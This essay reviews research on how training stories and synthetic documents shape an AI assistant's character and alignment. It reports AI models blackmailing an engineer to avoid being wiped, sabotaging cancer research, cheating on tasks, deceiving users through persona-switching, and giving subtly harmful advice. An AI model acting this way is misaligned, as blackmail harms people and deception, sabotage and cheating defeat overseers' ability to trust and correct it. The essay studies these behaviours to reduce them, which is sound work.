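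Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows what happened at the 2024 Olympics, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers reward the model for denying knowledge of those Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies. The model might also produce a story around the Assistant, such as one in which a helpful machine slowly becomes corrupt without having planned to.

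One experiment counts against the simplest version of the operating system view. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. In its continuations, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1%. The pretrained version usually gave both sides of the coin about equal chances in such tests. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected text outside its own turns, which could mean that the model has goals of its own or only that the character's traits influence other text. The researchers say they are unsure how complete their account is.

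### A reader who closes the book

People also simulate characters when they read, but they already have identities of their own. A woman who opens *Crime and Punishment* has memories, friends and a horror of murder. A model at the start of pretraining has none of these, and no character of its own, good or bad.

A reader of *Crime and Punishment* can follow Raskolnikov's plan and feel his dread while having a hope of her own, that he won't go through with it. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting any character well, but it doesn't require the model to have hopes of its own about what the character will do.

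A reader has her own character before she opens a book and still has it when she closes it, so she can judge the book's ideas and keep or reject them. Pretraining also makes lasting changes to a model, but at that stage the model has no settled character that could decide which changes to keep. Developers later choose the Assistant as the default character, which is itself largely made from books and other texts.

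This contrast is stronger for adults than for small children, who also form part of their character from stories. The Assistant is also less stable than a reader's self. Emotional conversations can make a model drift away from it, and asking a model to repeat a word many times has made it produce something like raw training text instead.

Once post-training has established the Assistant character, training a model on further stories puts it in a position more like the reader's. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, on subjects the stories had not covered, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it and in none in which the user stayed polite.

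A second experiment conveyed helpers' feelings about spreadsheets only through body language. In one story, a helper's fingers pause over the keyboard when a colleague mentions spreadsheets, but he gives good advice and never complains. A model trained on 4,000 stories with such reluctant helpers chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories whose helpers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. A human reader would also infer from the pause that the man dislikes spreadsheets, but she would be less likely to start avoiding them herself.

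The Assistant was more likely to adopt the habits of characters who resembled it. In one set of stories, when someone told the characters not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees and dismissive characters began talking about crows. The trained model picked up the bee habit in about 50% of test conversations and the crow habit in about 10%. When an instruction made the model dismissive, the pattern reversed. The researchers say such results may conflict with the persona selection model because the stories contained no AIs, but Marks and colleagues already hold that the Assistant draws on human characters.

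### Stories about machines

If models learn most from characters who resemble the Assistant, stories about AI could matter more than their small share of the training text suggests, and many of those stories end badly. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, the researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), warned that predictions of badly behaved AI might help to produce it. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment (misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend). Turner wanted developers to change how they train models, and did not want people to stop discussing the danger.

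In a reply, Bronson Schoen pointed out that stories about people might have a similar effect. Researchers traced which texts had most influenced a model's statement that it preferred to keep running. The most influential was a script featuring HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the second was a story about a man dying of thirst who faces a snake.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested Turner's hypothesis by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They removed most writing about AI from one model's training text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, mostly written by other language models, that made up about 1% of the text. These included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction passages, and each described an AI in a high-stakes situation, what it chose and why it rejected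 the alternative. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Some questions were drawn from articles and others from textbooks, and the team wrote training documents only about the situations in the article questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last column, the team also gave every model the same post-training and told it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

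| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it also helped with the textbook questions. Post-training reduced the advantage over the ordinary model from 36 percentage points to 25. Guessing would give 50%, so the 45% may only show that the ordinary model had learned little about what an AI should do, which the documents then supplied.

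The third row is harder to explain, because after post-training the model that had read about misaligned AIs behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, misalignment after post-training was 42% or 43%, higher than the ordinary model's 34%.

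The team came closer to literature in a side experiment with public-domain novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. This fiction reduced misalignment far less than the documents about high-stakes choices. The comparison doesn't show that fiction is a poor way to teach character in general, because much of a novel is plot and scenery, and the other documents were much more like the test questions.

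### Reasons for not blackmailing Kyle

In a fictional test, a model reads a company's emails and learns that the man about to wipe it is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose him. Anthropic's researchers wanted to correct this behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, and that when the model had to act on its own, it treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do.

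The team therefore trained models on stories about admirable AIs and synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. With a large, well-made collection of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

The researchers then added about 12,000 stories that narrated a character's reasons and inner state as well as its actions. Characters set boundaries, coped with self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation, and the narrator described how they did it. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the earlier documents alone. A rate of 30%, for example, would fall to between 10% and 23%. Novelists have always been able to show a character's reasons in this way, but the team does not know whether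 describing the characters' inner lives caused the improvement, and thinks that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well.

Another experiment tested the effect of reasons more directly, using transcripts of an assistant at work instead of stories. Researchers collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant could have done something unethical to achieve its goal but didn't. Training on them lowered the average rate of unethical behavior on three tests, including one for blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with an added instruction, such as to be open and to defer to people on important decisions, and removed the instruction before training. These answers discussed the ethics at greater length, and training on the best version of them lowered the rate to about 3%.

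Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from good conduct alone. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons. In a sample answer written without the added instruction, the assistant still gives a reason for refusing to commit sabotage, which is that it would compromise its integrity. The better answers therefore had more reasons, and perhaps better ones. Some may also have described better conduct, such as objecting openly to an unfair rule.

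A smaller set of transcripts, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, is stronger evidence that the training carried over to new cases. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of transcripts that closely resembled the test. A model that had learned only "don't blackmail people who want to shut you down" would have gained little from advising a user on a copyright dispute. Quality also mattered, since misalignment was 19% instead of about 1% when the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution.

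### When the effect did not carry over

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about aligned AIs (roughly 340 million tokens). A second copy got the same amount of text about misaligned AIs, and a third got neither. They then trained all three to solve math and coding problems, with no safety training.

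On Tice's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most of the seven sets of chat tests, including one that used real ChatGPT conversations, reading about good rather than bad AIs made little difference. The model that had read about good AIs did better on a blackmail test, but the one that had read about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well as the model that had read neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

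The type of test explains part of the disagreement with Tice and colleagues, since both teams found an effect on questions close to the training documents. OpenAI's result on blackmail also agrees with Anthropic's. The amount of text is a less likely explanation, because one of Anthropic's successful collections was about as large as OpenAI's.

Narrated reasons may account for some of the rest, but Tice's documents also explained why the AI chose as it did. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's material described a whole character, while Tice's short documents described one decision at a time. But Tice's longer stories, which described characters, worked less well than the short documents. Tice's models were much smaller than Anthropic's and were evaluated on a different test, so the two findings may not conflict.

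Later safety training is another possible explanation. OpenAI left it out to isolate the effect of the documents. Anthropic went on to train its models on conversations that included some examples of good conduct. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour. Perhaps the documents supply a good character and later training has to connect it with the Assistant. To find out, researchers would need to train the same model on the same stories, with and without later safety training, and run both teams' tests on each version.

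Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show that later training can easily stop a model from acting on values it learned from reading, even if it still endorses them. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning ships' crews fairly, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When fairness and cost later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. If 164 of the examples favoured the cheaper crew over the fair one, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation.

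### Doubts about self-fulfilling stories

The AI Futures Project wrote a widely read scenario about dangerous AI, so it has an interest in whether such stories do harm. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before the experiments of 2026, argued that post-training has much more influence than pretraining. Claude behaves mostly like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not like the Terminator. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, documents saying that Claude cheats on its tasks made it cheat more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect. The group also called any one story "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and noted that good stories could improve a model if bad ones could corrupt it.

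OpenAI's results and those of Baines and colleagues support the claim about post-training. Tice's results count against it, though the post-training in that study was simpler than what leading companies use and did not target the dangers it tested. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the blackmail, pretraining matters most in situations that post-training has not covered. Developers can't cover every situation, so stories may influence models most in situations where nobody has thought to test for that influence.

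The stronger argument is that one book is too small a part of a model's training data to matter. Tice's team used almost 15 million documents, and one more novel about an evil computer could not have as much effect on a model.

### Learned, recalled or selected

These experiments again raise the question of whether stories give new moral knowledge or clarify old knowledge. A model might learn a new concept or use something it already knew, but it might also play a different character.

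A new concept is the least likely explanation for the fall in blackmail. Models that threatened Kyle often wrote beforehand that their plan could count as blackmail and called it an ethical grey area, so they already had the concept and some idea that it was a problem. New concepts may matter more when developers want a character that is rare in existing books, such as one that is comfortable with being switched off. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to build a character from the start by inserting its first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of a model's pretraining documents. Their models followed the character's principles better than models that met the reflections only near the end of pretraining. The benefit shrank when post-training used answers in a different voice.

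OpenAI found that documents about badly behaved AIs sometimes improved a model's behaviour. This strange result would make sense if the documents brought forward knowledge the model already had. OpenAI suggests that any documents on the subject may make the danger more prominent for the model. Readers can also learn from bad examples, such as Emma's joke about Miss Bates.

The best explanation for why names matter is that they affect which character the model plays. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though the model knew just as much about sabotage under either name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think.

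The most plausible account combines the second and third possibilities: training mostly revises a character the model can already play, drawing on moral knowledge the model already has. Some of that knowledge is hard to change. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented cheating on tasks as acceptable. The models then spoke well of cheating, but they still became broadly misaligned when later training taught them to cheat, so the documents had not removed the association between cheating and a bad character.

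Selection can also favour a moral view for reasons unrelated to its merits. In another experiment from *Story Imprinting*, characters argued about whether to prioritise future generations or people alive today. The stories mentioned each character's university in passing, for instance on a sweatshirt or a cup. When the defenders of future generations came from universities like Yale and their opponents from universities like Wichita State, the trained model favoured future generations in 55% of its open-ended answers. When the researchers assigned the universities at random, it did so in 28%. They suspect that the model represents the Assistant as similar to people from elite universities, and so learns more from characters who attended one. The sweatshirt might sway a human reader too, but she could notice its influence and ask whether the argument was sound.
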